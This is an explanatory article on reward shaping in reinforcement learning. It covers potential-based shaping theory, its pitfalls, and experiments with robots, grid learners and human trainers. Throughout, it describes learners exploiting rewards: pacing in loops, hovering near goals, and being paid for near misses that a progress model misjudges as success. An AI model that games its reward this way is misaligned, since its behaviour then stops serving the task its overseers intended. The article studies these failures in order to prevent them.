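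If any two routes from the same state earn different totals of progress reward, someone could design a task in which the less rewarded route is better by less than that difference. Adding the progress reward would then make the worse route score higher. Only a reward that gives the same total on every endless route from a given state avoids this. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, proved that such rewards are exactly the potential-based ones with bounded potentials. They compare these rewards to forces such as gravity, where the energy needed to climb a hill depends only on where the path starts and ends.

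The 1999 converse assumes that the overseer knows nothing about how the task works, so any state might lead directly to any other. Real overseers know more. In a grid, for instance, they know that the learner can't jump from one corner to the opposite one. Jenner and colleagues showed that this kind of knowledge often doesn't help. If the overseer knows the task is a grid but not where the walls are, potential-based shaping is still the only additive reward that is sure to be safe. Their proof assumes that wherever a state might lead to two different next states, the learner might have a separate action for reaching each.

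An overseer who knows the task completely does have more freedom to change the rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes keep the same actions best in a known task. Roughly, the overseer can set the rewards for inferior actions as low as they like, as long as the best actions remain best in every state. In the plain corridor, a fine of 5 for each step back is therefore safe, because no good plan includes a step back. But if the learner needs a key from cell 0, going back for it from cell 3 brings fines of 15, which is more than the reward of 10 at the goal. To use this freedom, the overseer has to know which actions are best, which is usually what the training is meant to find out.

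Another solution is to make the reward depend on the learner's history. Bahrpeyma describes Generalized Reward Matching, a method by Forbes and colleagues that starts from almost any bonus and subtracts all of it before the episode ends. No deduction may come before the bonus it cancels, and deductions grow with the delay to make up for discounting. The learner can collect bonuses for exploring, for example, but will have gained nothing from them by the end of the episode.

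### A first guess instead of a lasting incentive

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how rewards that always cancel can still help in Q-learning, a common method in which the learner keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each step, the learner adds the reward it has just received to γ times its highest estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum.

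Suppose two such learners are in the corridor. One receives potential-based shaping and starts with every estimate at 0. The other gets no shaping, but its estimates for both moves in each cell start at that cell's potential, which is 0 in cell 0, 1 in cell 1, and so on. Both step from cell 2 to cell 3. The first learner's error is 0.97, because it receives a shaping reward of 0.97 and its estimates are all 0. The second receives no reward, but its best estimate for cell 3 is 3, which is worth 2.97 after discounting. Subtracting its old estimate of 2 gives the same error of 0.97.

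This is no coincidence. The first learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

where max Q(s′, ·) is its highest estimate for the next state. The second learner's estimates are higher by the potential, so its error is

r + γ[max Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

The two expressions are equal. If both learners have the same experiences, they make the same corrections, and their estimates for a state always differ by Φ(s). Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, which are the same for both learners. Wiewiora's examples include always picking the action with the highest estimate, and doing so except for an occasional random move. Under such rules, the two learners have the same probability of choosing any given action. When the states are few enough to list, Wiewiora therefore recommends setting the starting estimates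 to the potentials and leaving the rewards unchanged.

Potential-based shaping gives the learner a first guess about how good each state is, which experience gradually replaces. The corridor's old forward reward instead made pacing permanently more valuable, and more training could only confirm that.

The best potential for each state is the highest return available from it. With these potentials, every best action earns exactly 0 in total and every other action earns less. In the corridor, the potentials for cells 0 to 3 would be 9.70, 9.80, 9.90 and 10. Each step forward then earns 0 and each step back earns about −0.2, so a learner can find the way by comparing immediate rewards alone. However, an overseer who knew these potentials would already have solved the task.

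Shaping gives the learner a first guess at the value of each state, but it can't replace a reward for finishing. If the corridor's task reward is removed and the shaping is kept, finishing from cell 3 is worth −3, the same as pacing forever, so the learner has no reason to prefer finishing. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, state more generally that the incentive to end in a goal state has to come from the task reward. Because the guarantee only protects whatever the task reward already favours, an overseer who can't recognise a finished task gains little from it.

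Wiewiora's equivalence holds in fewer cases than the theorem about best policies. Müller and Kudenko note that it fails when the potentials change during training, even though the best policies can stay the same. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it holds for neural networks or for learners whose choices depend on the absolute size of the estimates. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that a version holds for learners that train a policy alongside a separate estimate of V, but only approximately when the software rescales rewards, as theirs did.

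### Keeping the account straight

To comply, an overseer must penalise the learner for losing progress by exactly as much as it rewarded the gain, after allowing for discounting. Sliding from cell 3 to cell 0 then brings a penalty of 3, because the penalty depends on the two cells and not on the number of steps. The allowance for discounting also means that standing still in cell 3 brings a penalty of 0.03 per step. If the overseer leaves it out and rewards the change in potential, a lap from cell 2 to cell 3 and back earns 0.01 after discounting. This is unlikely to matter beside a task reward of 10, but the best behaviour is no longer guaranteed to stay the same. For a myopic learner, with γ = 0, the formula gives a reward of −Φ(s) whatever the learner does, so it provides no guidance.

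Potentials can also fix a one-time bonus. The side room off cell 3 gave a bonus of 1, which led the learner to take a detour. Suppose that having visited the room instead adds 1 to the potential until the episode ends, and ignore the potentials of the cells. The learner receives 0.99 on entering, loses 0.01 on the way back to cell 3 and loses 1 at the goal. The detour leaves it with 9.80, compared with 10 for going straight to the goal, so the learner no longer has a reason to take the detour. The reward functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for grid worlds didn't follow such rules, so Wang and colleagues claim no guarantee for them.

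An overseer can also change the scores during training, provided that the amount subtracted when the learner leaves a state equals the potential used when it arrived. Devlin and Kudenko established this condition in 2012, and Bahrpeyma sets it out. Suppose the overseer gave cell 3 a score of 3 when the learner arrived, then decides it deserves 5. The amount subtracted when the learner leaves this time is still 3, and the new score applies from the next arrival. If 5 were subtracted instead, the two amounts would no longer cancel.

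A teacher could reward hours of study in this way by adding them to a pupil's potential, but would have to cancel all the credit at the end of the course. The credit could then guide the pupil during the course without counting towards the final total.

Some engineers who train language models on long tasks reject that last condition. If the overseer takes back all progress rewards at the end, then without discounting, every failed attempt at a problem has the same total, however close it came. Again, training that compares attempts can't favour the failed ones that came closer. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) lets failed attempts keep their final potential as partial credit. *Tev* (2026), a method for training models on long tasks with a final pass-or-fail check, also gives credit for partial progress, but ensures that any attempt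 that passes outscores any that fails.

Both methods still reward changes in a score, so undoing work and doing it again gets no extra reward. But partial credit can make a learner too cautious. Suppose a model has a score of 0.8 and one move left, which has a 60 per cent chance of completing the task for a score of 1 and otherwise ruins the work, leaving 0. Making the move gives an average score of 0.6, so the model gets more reward by stopping at 0.8. If only finished work were rewarded, it would get more on average by making the move.

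## Why can a learner still get stuck under potential-based shaping?

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a learner still has to find that policy. This guarantee relies on whole episodes, in which the extra rewards add up to the same total whatever the learner does. But a learner changes its behaviour after single steps or short stretches, over which the extra rewards differ a lot. With unlimited time and constant exploration, it would eventually recover from a bad start, but real training stops after a set number of steps, and some learners spend all of them in the wrong place.

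### Why lava can pay more than the way forward

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this gap in their grids, where a learner has to find the opening in a wall or a strip of lava. The map changes with every episode, and each episode lasts at most 324 steps. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no task reward. Reaching the goal earns a task reward of up to 1, with slightly less for slower routes. The learner has no memory and sees only 7 × 7 cells of the grid in some runs and 5 × 5 in others.

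They compared two potentials, each of which is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One is based on the straight-line distance to the goal and ignores obstacles. The other is based on the length of the shortest walkable route, which goes through the opening. A program computes both from a full map that the learner never sees. The researchers ran each combination of task, view and reward ten times, for 3 million steps per run, and registered their main comparisons in advance. The table shows the lava results. Early deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps of training.

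| Potential | Final success, 7 × 7 view | Early deaths, 7 × 7 view | Final success, 5 × 5 view | Early deaths, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 23% | 71% | 19% |
| Straight line | 61% | 53% | 71% | 58% |
| Shortest route | 93% | 29% | 89% | 43% |

Learners without shaping mostly failed because they never found the opening. With the larger view, 88 per cent of their timed-out episodes ended on the near side of the lava. The shortest-route potential points to the opening, and learners trained with it learned faster. The evidence for this was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential had no detectable effect on learning speed.

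Both potentials increased early deaths, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted from the formula. Lava is a terminal state, so its potential is 0, the same as the goal's. Suppose the learner is halfway to the goal, where the straight-line potential is −0.5. Stepping into lava raises the potential to 0 and earns 0.5, whereas the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying has no advantage, because a learner that walks on to the goal receives the same 0.5 in shaping, spread over several steps, plus the task reward. But a beginner that has never reached the goal has had no task reward to learn from, and the training method in this experiment gives most weight to rewards that closely follow an action.

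Lowering the potential of the cells beside the lava didn't help. It discourages the learner from approaching those cells, but it also increases the reward for the final step into the lava and penalises approaching the opening.

In the wall task with the smaller view, shaping caused a different failure. Three of the ten runs with the shortest-route potential never learned, while all ten runs without shaping did. Nearly all training episodes in the failed runs ran out of time. One possible cause was a small reward for standing still. At a potential of −1 and γ = 0.99, each step spent standing still earns 0.01, which adds up to about 3 over 324 steps. In the failed runs, a timed-out episode earned a total of 2.5 to 2.8 before discounting, compared with 2.1 for an episode that reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar then raised every non-terminal potential by 1, which turns the reward for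 standing still into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so the cause remains unknown.

### Why every ending needs a potential of zero

Giving lava a potential of 0 caused deaths, but a nonzero potential can be worse. Over an episode of n steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out that the learner's actions influence the final state sₙ, so the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) can change which policy is best. The usual remedy, which Marek Grześ proposed in 2017, is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero.

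Suppose γ is so close to 1 that we can ignore discounting, and the learner is in a state with a potential of 2. One exit leads to a dead end whose potential the overseer has left at 5. The other leads to the goal, which has a potential of 0 and a task reward of 1. The learner receives 5 − 2 = 3 for the dead end and 1 − 2 = −1 for the goal, so it gets more reward from the dead end, and more training will only reinforce that choice. If the overseer sets the dead end's potential to 0, the learner receives −2 for it, and the goal is better by exactly the task reward.

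It is easy to give a terminal state a nonzero potential by mistake when the potential measures how far the learner got. A robot that drops a cup just short of the shelf has carried it most of the way, so the state where it fails gets a high potential. The mistake is also likely when a model learns the potential from data. Bahrpeyma warns that learning won't necessarily give terminal states a potential of zero, so the programmer has to set it to zero.

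A drawback of the rule is that it treats good and bad endings alike. *Reward Machines* (2020) gives the example of a learner that has to fetch coffee without breaking any decorations. Breaking one ends the episode, but because the potentials are negative, it also earns a shaping reward of 0.9 before the learner has the coffee and 1.0 afterwards. The overseer can't give bad endings a lower potential without losing the guarantee.

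Setting the potential of terminal states to zero also cancels the credit for episodes that end close to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore lets terminal states keep their potentials. This gives up the guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it keeps encouraging the learner to move towards promising states.

Time limits complicate the rule because they can end an episode in any state. Müller and Kudenko treat that state as terminal and set its potential to zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar leave the potential at its usual value, so up to 4 per cent of it remains after 324 steps. With a limit of 50 steps, about 60 per cent would remain.

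The right potential to use at a cut-off depends on how the learner's software handles it. If the software treats the episode as over, no later deductions will cancel the leftover shaping reward, so the potential has to be zero. If it adds an estimate of what the learner would have gone on to earn, that estimate already includes the later deductions, so the usual potential is correct.

If a method sets the last shaping *reward* to zero instead of the last *potential*, the learner keeps the credit for the progress it had made by the step before. *AtomicRL* (2026), a method for long robot tasks, gives no shaping reward on the final step, including when time runs out, so a failed episode that ends at a high potential receives more shaping reward than one that ends at a low potential. *AtomicRL* also reduces the weight of the shaping reward during training, which makes this leftover credit smaller.

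### The size and offset of the potential

Adding the same constant to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the return of every policy equally. Yet Müller and Kudenko found that the constant can determine whether a learner succeeds at all in the time it has. Suppose a Q-learner starts with all its estimates at Q₀. After its first try at an action, it moves the estimate towards R + γQ₀, where R is the task reward plus the shaping reward. The estimate rises if

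R > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if R is smaller. Ideally, moves to a higher potential are above this threshold and all other moves are at or below it, so that the learner repeats a good move after trying it once.

A learner can get stuck even with a perfect potential. Müller and Kudenko tested one in a 25 × 25 grid, where every best move earned 0 and every other move earned less. Learners whose estimates started at 0 learned quickly. If the estimates start at 1, every move earns less than expected, so the learner has to try them all, perhaps several times. If they start at −1, even a poor move can earn more than expected, so the learner may keep repeating whichever move it tried first. Learners whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not found a good route after 100,000 steps.

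They solve this by shifting the potential to suit the starting estimates. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state raises the shaping reward by b on every step except the last. They choose b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the starting estimate and r is the usual task reward per step. They tested starting estimates of −1, 0 and 1 in a grid where only the goal gave a reward. In each case, only the learner with the matching shift found the best policy within 250,000 steps.

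The exception for the last step can cause a learner to get stuck. Suppose the corridor subtracts 1 for every step and adds 10 at the goal, with γ = 0.99 and estimates that start at 0. Then b is 1, which lowers the potential of every cell by 100. A step forward from cell 0 now earns 0.99, as it should, but jumping into a pit beside cell 0, which ends the episode, earns 99. Walking to the goal is still worth about 6.8 more than jumping into the pit, as it was without shaping, but a beginner that falls in once has good reason to do it again.

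Müller and Kudenko saw something similar in a grid with a penalty of 1 per step. They treated running out of time as the end of an episode, so the learner got a large shaping reward wherever it was when time ran out. In some runs, the learner got stuck moving back and forth around a place where an earlier episode had timed out, while in others it learned very quickly. The shift worked reliably in Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley.

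If the potential is larger than the goal reward, reaching the goal brings a net loss, which can also discourage a learner early in training. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend keeping the potential below that reward.

Slow progress can also bring penalties. If a potential climbs evenly from 0 to 0.9 over 500 steps and γ is 0.99, each step adds only 0.0018. Once the potential passes about 0.18, discounting takes away more than that, so good steps earn a negative reward. Standing still would bring a larger penalty, so the best policy is unaffected, but the negative reward may steer a beginner away from good steps. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem with potentials that grow exponentially, so that the smallest amount of progress that earns a positive reward is the same everywhere.

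### Can any advice be turned into a potential?

Advice such as "go right or down" is often easier to give than a score for every state. The 2015 method of Harutyunyan and colleagues was meant to convert any such advice into potentials. The learner keeps a second table, Φ(s, a), with an entry for every action in every state. It trains this table on the advice with the sign reversed, as if each piece of advice were a cost, and receives the shaping reward

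F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is its next action. Once the table has settled, Φ(s, a) equals γΦ(s′, a′) minus the advice, on average, so F equals the advice itself. The learner then receives much the same reward as if the overseer had simply paid for following the advice, which can create a loop.

In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found an error in the proof that the original method preserves the best policy. The intermediate shaping terms cancel, but they leave −Φ(s, a), which varies with the action, unlike the −Φ(s) left by ordinary shaping. To recover the best policy, the learner has to add the current Φ(s, a) back before choosing an action. The original method used Φ's starting values instead, which were all zero, so it corrected nothing.

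Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a 2 × 2 grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and bad advice that gave 1 for each move away from the goal. With γ set to 0.3, a learner that starts beside the goal and steps away and back forever earns 1 + 0.09 + 0.008 + …, or about 1.1, slightly more than the 1 for reaching the goal. Learners using the original method did not converge to the best policy, even with more random exploration. Learners using the corrected version did, but when the advice was good, they learned more slowly than a learner with no advice.

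Their alternative keeps the advice out of the reward. The learner estimates the task return Q and the advice table Φ separately, then picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The minus sign undoes the reversal of the advice. The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 over a set number of episodes. This learner overcame the bad advice and learned faster with good advice, both in the small grid and in the larger tasks from 2015. But Behboudian and colleagues tuned that number separately for each kind of advice. In the small grid, they used 5 episodes for the bad advice and 50 for the good. An overseer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't tune the number this way.

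Fading out the progress reward worked badly in a harder task. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, used the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must explore a lot to score at all. They gave the learner a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states and faded it out over the first half of training. The learner's score dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

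Learners did worse when all bonuses were taken back at the end of the episode, and they never scored. Because of discounting, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99 requires a deduction of about 23,000. Taking each bonus back one step after it was given avoided such large deductions, but learners still scored significantly less than when the bonus was left alone.

Forbes and colleagues' own method lets the total bonus depend on what the learner does. The learner estimates its future task reward and its future bonuses separately. Each time the learner acts, the program checks whether the action is worse than the learner's usual behaviour on task reward alone. If the action is worse but the bonus would make it look at least as good, the program cuts the bonus just enough that the action still looks worse. If the action is as good or better but the bonuses would make it look worse,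 the program raises its bonus. It leaves all other bonuses unchanged.

A version that phased in these corrections during training scored higher than the plain bonus (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each), and every version beat fading. Phasing in the corrections makes sense because a learner that has never scored can't yet tell which actions help with the task. However, these results come from only one game, and the guarantee depends on accurate estimates.

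### Potentials from pictures

For a robot with a camera, even a rough score for each state can be hard to write by hand. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gets these scores using a model that interprets images and text. The model is given two pictures from the robot's attempts and a short description of the goal, and picks the picture closer to the goal. A second, smaller model is trained to produce scores that match these choices. The program scales the scores to between 0 and 0.9, just below the task reward of 1, and uses them as potentials. It collects new comparisons as the robot reaches new places.

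Experiments tested the method on seven simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a window, pressing a button and switching on a light. The image models were small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and chose correctly between 48 and 75 per cent of the time. Always choosing the picture in the same position would be correct 49.5 per cent of the time. On four of the tasks, the model chose the second picture at least 80 per cent of the time.

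Shaping still sped up learning on the five tasks where the choices were better than chance, and helped slightly on the other two. On three of the five, using the learned scores directly as an extra reward interfered with learning good policies. In a separate door-opening test, the learner still mastered the task when every comparison was deliberately wrong, though it tended to do worse at first.

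Each main comparison had only five runs. The tasks also avoid the problem with endings, because episodes always last the full time and the robot can't gain by ending one early. It earns a reward of 1 for every step the object is in place, so staying at the goal is what the designers want.

### Robots that hover near the goal

Many robot tasks do have a risky last step, and progress rewards can encourage a robot to put it off. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model on about 3,400 hours of video to estimate a robot's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. The obvious reward is the change in this estimate, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which differs from potential-based shaping only in the missing γ. Over an endless episode, its discounted total is

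−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + …]

so the learner gains by spending time in states with a high score.

Suppose a robot is holding a plug next to a socket, with its progress at 0.9. If it inserts the plug, progress rises to 1 and it receives a task reward of 1. If it slips, progress falls permanently to 0.3. If the shaping reward is simply the change in progress, the robot gets nothing for holding still, gains 1.1 in total by inserting the plug and loses 0.6 by slipping. It therefore gets more reward on average by holding still unless its chance of success is above about 35 per cent.

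With potential-based shaping, holding still forever gives a total reward of −0.9, and so does slipping and never recovering. Success gives 0.1 after the final deduction, so an attempt with any chance of success is better than holding still.

Tan and colleagues tested real robots on three tasks, with and without potential-based shaping. The average success rate was 85.0 per cent with shaping and 41.3 per cent without it. They report that without it, the robots settled in "good-enough" states and didn't finish the tasks.

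Other robot projects have run into the same problem. In *Dejavu* (2025), a robot rewarded for resembling recorded successes could exploit the reward by finding a similar pose and "vibrating in place". The designers added separate terms for progress, movement, idling and time, which worked in their tests but come with no guarantee. In *Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated humanoid must climb a ladder and change a light bulb. The bulb stays in its socket once fitted, so rewarding that state at every step would encourage the robot to wait until time ran out. The designers reward changes in progress instead. Some projects still use plain differences, including *Grana* (2026), which trains robots on recorded behaviour.

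Converting a progress estimate into potentials doesn't help if the same estimate also decides when the task is finished. In *Robo-Dopamine*, the robot receives the task reward when its estimated progress reaches 0.95. The model that estimates progress correctly classified 92.8 per cent of 180 real attempts, which included partial successes and failures. If it mistakes a near miss for success, the robot receives the task reward for the near miss, and shaping preserves the incentive to repeat it. *RoboReward* (2026) includes an example of such an error, in which Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robots, gave full marks to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel, not clearly placed on it.

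Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that one likely source of error is that many models learn from recordings of successful attempts, in which later pictures count as more progress. Tests that use only such recordings can't show whether a model recognises progress or just how much time has passed. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that when progress and elapsed time diverge, most of the models it evaluated follow elapsed time.

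If the reward were the plain difference between successive progress scores, a robot could earn reward from such a model just by waiting. Potential-based shaping with a terminal potential of zero would cancel that reward. But if the same score also decided when the task was complete, waiting long enough would count as success. *Event2Reward* (2026) avoids this by taking the completion reward from the environment and using the progress model only for potentials, which are set to zero at terminal states.

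## Do human trainers create reward loops?

A program can track rewards and penalties as exactly as potential-based shaping requires, but a person who praises and scolds by hand does not. Whether this leads to reward loops depends partly on what people think they are doing when they reward a learner, which Ho and colleagues tested with Fido's task.

### Incentives or messages

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) compares two accounts of how people teach. In the first, feedback as reinforcement, a trainer uses rewards as incentives and expects the learner to do whatever earns the most. In the second, feedback as communication, a trainer uses rewards to mark actions as right or wrong and expects the learner to work out what they mean. Suppose two-year-old Alex uses the toilet for the first time and his parents give him sweets. On the first account, they hope he concludes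 that the toilet is a good way to get sweets. On the second, they hope he concludes that using the toilet must be right, because they gave him sweets. The paper points out that psychologists have often assumed such feedback works through ordinary reward learning.

The first account suits the familiar learner that maximises its return. The second suits what Ho and colleagues call an action-signalling learner, which starts with every policy the trainer might have in mind and uses feedback to work out which is most likely. Their yard is a 3 × 3 grid, and a policy chooses one move for each tile outside the house, so there are 2,592 possible policies. In the simplest version, all of them start out equally likely. Feedback f runs from −1 for a shock to +1 for a biscuit, and each piece multiplies the odds that the move was right by e²ᶠ.

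A biscuit therefore multiplies the odds that the rewarded move is correct by about 7.4. In the starting corner, where the dog can only go up or right, one biscuit for going up raises the probability that "up" is correct from 50 to 88 per cent. A second raises it to 98 per cent. This learner has no reason to go back for more biscuits, however many the trainer gives.

A reward loop can therefore help tell the two accounts apart. Trainers who use rewards as incentives would be expected to avoid creating loops, or to remove them once a learner starts repeating the same actions, while trainers who use rewards to send messages have no need to worry about them.

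### Rating one move at a time

The dog starts in the bottom left corner of the grid, and the house is in the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are garden. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

In the first experiment, 39 trainers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, each rated 24 single moves that covered every possible move, each made by a different dog. They rated the moves on a slider marked with a mild shock (−1), scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0), praise (+0.5) and treats (+1).

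Afterwards, Ho and colleagues asked the trainers whether a dog would prefer certain combinations of feedback to none. For example, 35 of the 39 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises than nothing. A longer loop counted only if the trainer's answers implied that a dog would find it worth walking. By this test, 36 of the 39 trainers created at least one loop.

In one six-step loop, the dog goes up twice and right once along the path, down twice through the garden, and then left, out of the garden, to where it started. A trainer who marks each move as right or wrong will reward the first three steps and the last one, and punish only the two steps down. On average, the trainers' ratings for the six moves added up to +1.20.

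The trainers fell into two large groups and a few smaller ones. One group of 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another group of 16 rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even if the dog was walking away from the house. Their dogs could earn a reward at every step by going back and forth on the path. Most of this group had understood the task, since 11 of them had written beforehand that the dog should go to the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that these trainers may have been teaching "stay on the path" first and leaving the rest for later. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier conference paper by Ho, Littman and colleagues on the same experiment, reports only one trainer whose feedback followed the pattern suited to a reward-maximising dog.

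Ho and colleagues also tested whether combining shocks and biscuits with scolding and praise in one scale had confused the result, since trainers might use the first pair as incentives and the second as messages. They gave 40 new people a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and 40 others a scale with only milder and stronger forms of scolding and praise. In the first group 36 people created loops, compared with 35 in the second.

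### Do trainers stop rewarding what the dog has learned?

A trainer who rates unfamiliar dogs one move at a time cannot apply the second half of Skinner's rule. A trainer who gradually withdrew the rewards along the path might create loops at first but remove them by the time the dog knew the way.

To test this, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight short "game days". The trainers believed they were teaching it, but the dog followed a script. It improved until day 5, walked the correct route on days 6 and 7, and walked the six-step loop on day 8. The trainers had reduced their rewards for the steps along the path only slightly, and the loop still earned an average of +0.67.

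In a longer version with 41 people, the dog had seven perfect days in a row before it walked the loop on day 12. This time the loop earned +0.19 on average, with an uncertainty range of −0.17 to +0.55, so the true average may be zero. The loop had a positive total for only some trainers, 24 of the 37 in the shorter version and 21 of the 41 in the longer one, according to Ho's thesis *Teaching Agents with Evaluative Feedback*, which covers the same experiments.

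Even on day 12, the steps along the path still earned roughly 0.43 each. That could be enough to keep a dog out of the house, depending on how the trainer responds when it turns back. Suppose the dog is on the tile next to the house, going in earns a biscuit worth 1, and γ is 0.9. If the trainer ignores steps back, pacing is worth about 2.0, twice as much as going in. A penalty of just over 0.2 for each step back would make going in the better choice, and an ordinary scolding would exceed that. But many trainers in the first experiment praised the step back. The six-step loop doesn't include that step, so we can't tell from the day 12 result how many trainers had left the shorter pacing loop rewarding.

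Rewards shrink partly because people judge a move against what the learner did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told trainers that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal, and had it behave accordingly for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the same detour, which avoided the forbidden tiles but wasn't the shortest route. On a scale from −50 to 50, trainers of "bad" dogs gave the first step of the detour an average of +9.8, while trainers of "alright" dogs gave it −18.3 and trainers of "good" dogs gave it −10.8.

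This habit should work against ordinary loops, because a dog that keeps pacing isn't improving. But it could also create a slower loop, in which a learner gets worse and then earns praise for recovering. The dogs in these experiments followed scripts, so they couldn't exploit either kind of loop.

### When the learner takes advantage

For their third set of experiments, Ho and colleagues replaced the scripts with real learning algorithms. They ran three studies, each with 180 people divided equally among six algorithms. Two of the algorithms were action-signalling learners and four were reward maximisers. Training lasted ten days, and each day ended when the learner entered the house or had taken ten steps.

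They first used simulated trainers to check that all six algorithms could learn the task in that time. One trainer gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards, and it succeeded with every algorithm. Another rewarded each correct step and succeeded mainly with the action-signalling learners.

The human results looked much more like those of the second simulated trainer. People taught all six kinds of learner to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably went on to enter the house. Many of the reward maximisers collected the rewards on the path and turned back. The main result was the same in two further studies. In the second study, the learners never made random moves, which should have made their behaviour easier to interpret. In the third, the learner was a four-year-old boy who had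 to walk to the bathroom on the wooden floor, avoiding the white carpet.

The learners that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to train. Some were model-based, so they had a model of where each move led and could plan a route through the rewards. Others were model-free and had to learn the value of each move by trying it. People had less success training the model-based learners. In the two dog studies, they also had less success with learners that started with optimistic estimates, which made them try more moves before settling on one. The effect of optimism was mixed in the study with the boy. According to Ho and colleagues, the weaker reward maximisers did better at the task only because they were worse at finding the most rewarding behaviour.

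Trainers could have responded by cutting the rewards for steps along the path, but on average they cut them no more for reward maximisers than for action-signalling learners. In the first study, they even gave slightly larger rewards to model-based dogs than to model-free ones.

Ho's thesis presents the trainers more favourably. It describes an experiment much like the second study. The dogs never moved at random, but their starting estimates were somewhat different. Several trainers said afterwards that they had realised the dog was trying to get more rewards and had changed what they gave. The table shows how many trainers had at least one day on which the dog walked straight to the house.

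| Learner | Trainers with a perfect day |
|---|---|
| Action-signalling, all policies equally likely at first | 31 of 31 |
| Action-signalling, expects some tiles to be good or bad | 26 of 28 |
| Model-free, neutral start | 26 of 30 |
| Model-based, neutral start | 21 of 30 |
| Model-based, optimistic start | 10 of 25 |
| Model-free, optimistic start | 2 of 30 |

Among people who trained reward maximisers and had a perfect day, rewards for steps along the path fell before that day. Ho concluded that people do switch strategies when they can see clearly what the learner is doing. But the analysis left out everyone who never had a perfect day. Because a model-based dog walks straight in only when looping no longer earns it more reward, the analysis was likely to find falling rewards among the trainers who remained. It shows that some people can remove a reward loop, but the later averages suggest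 that most don't do so reliably.

The result in the last row of the table may mainly reflect the learner's high starting estimates rather than loops. The learner began by valuing every move at 2.5, while the most a trainer could give for entering the house was 1. As with the badly matched starting estimates in Müller and Kudenko's grids, every move would at first have returned less than estimated, and ten days may have been too short for the learner to recover.

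### Guidance and encouragement

People also use rewards to give hints and to encourage the learner. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a video game. Sophie used Q-learning in a kitchen with about 10,000 possible states. The trainers could send a positive or negative reward at any time, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about.

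The instructions described these rewards as feedback, but 15 of the 18 trainers rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with it, so the reward made sense only as a suggestion to pick it up. The algorithm treated it as a reward for whatever had just happened. Any trainer who rewards a learner for being about to do something risks teaching it to stay in that position.

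On average, 69.8 per cent of each trainer's rewards were positive. Most trainers favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said they believed she would learn better that way. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that trainers may have given up on negative rewards because Sophie didn't visibly react to them.

Reluctance to punish makes loops more likely, but loops can form without it. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, about half the moves were mistakes and the average rating was −0.03, almost exactly neutral, yet nearly every trainer created a loop.

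The learner's appearance may affect how positive people's feedback is. In a pilot study, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay showed 14 people recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy (*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, 2025). Half of the recordings showed clear failures. The average ratio of positive to negative feedback was 1.71 when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cuter one with larger eyes. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061).

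Despite this, 17 of the 18 trainers in the kitchen taught Sophie to bake the cake. They could train for as long as they liked, and her discount factor was only 0.75. At that value, pacing next to the goal in the five-cell corridor is worth 1.7, so a task reward of just over 0.7 makes finishing better. The trainers also rewarded a growing share of her actions during the first three quarters of training. Several said they had realised their feedback was working, even though Sophie didn't respond to it immediately.

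### Are trainers sending messages, or expecting a short-sighted learner?

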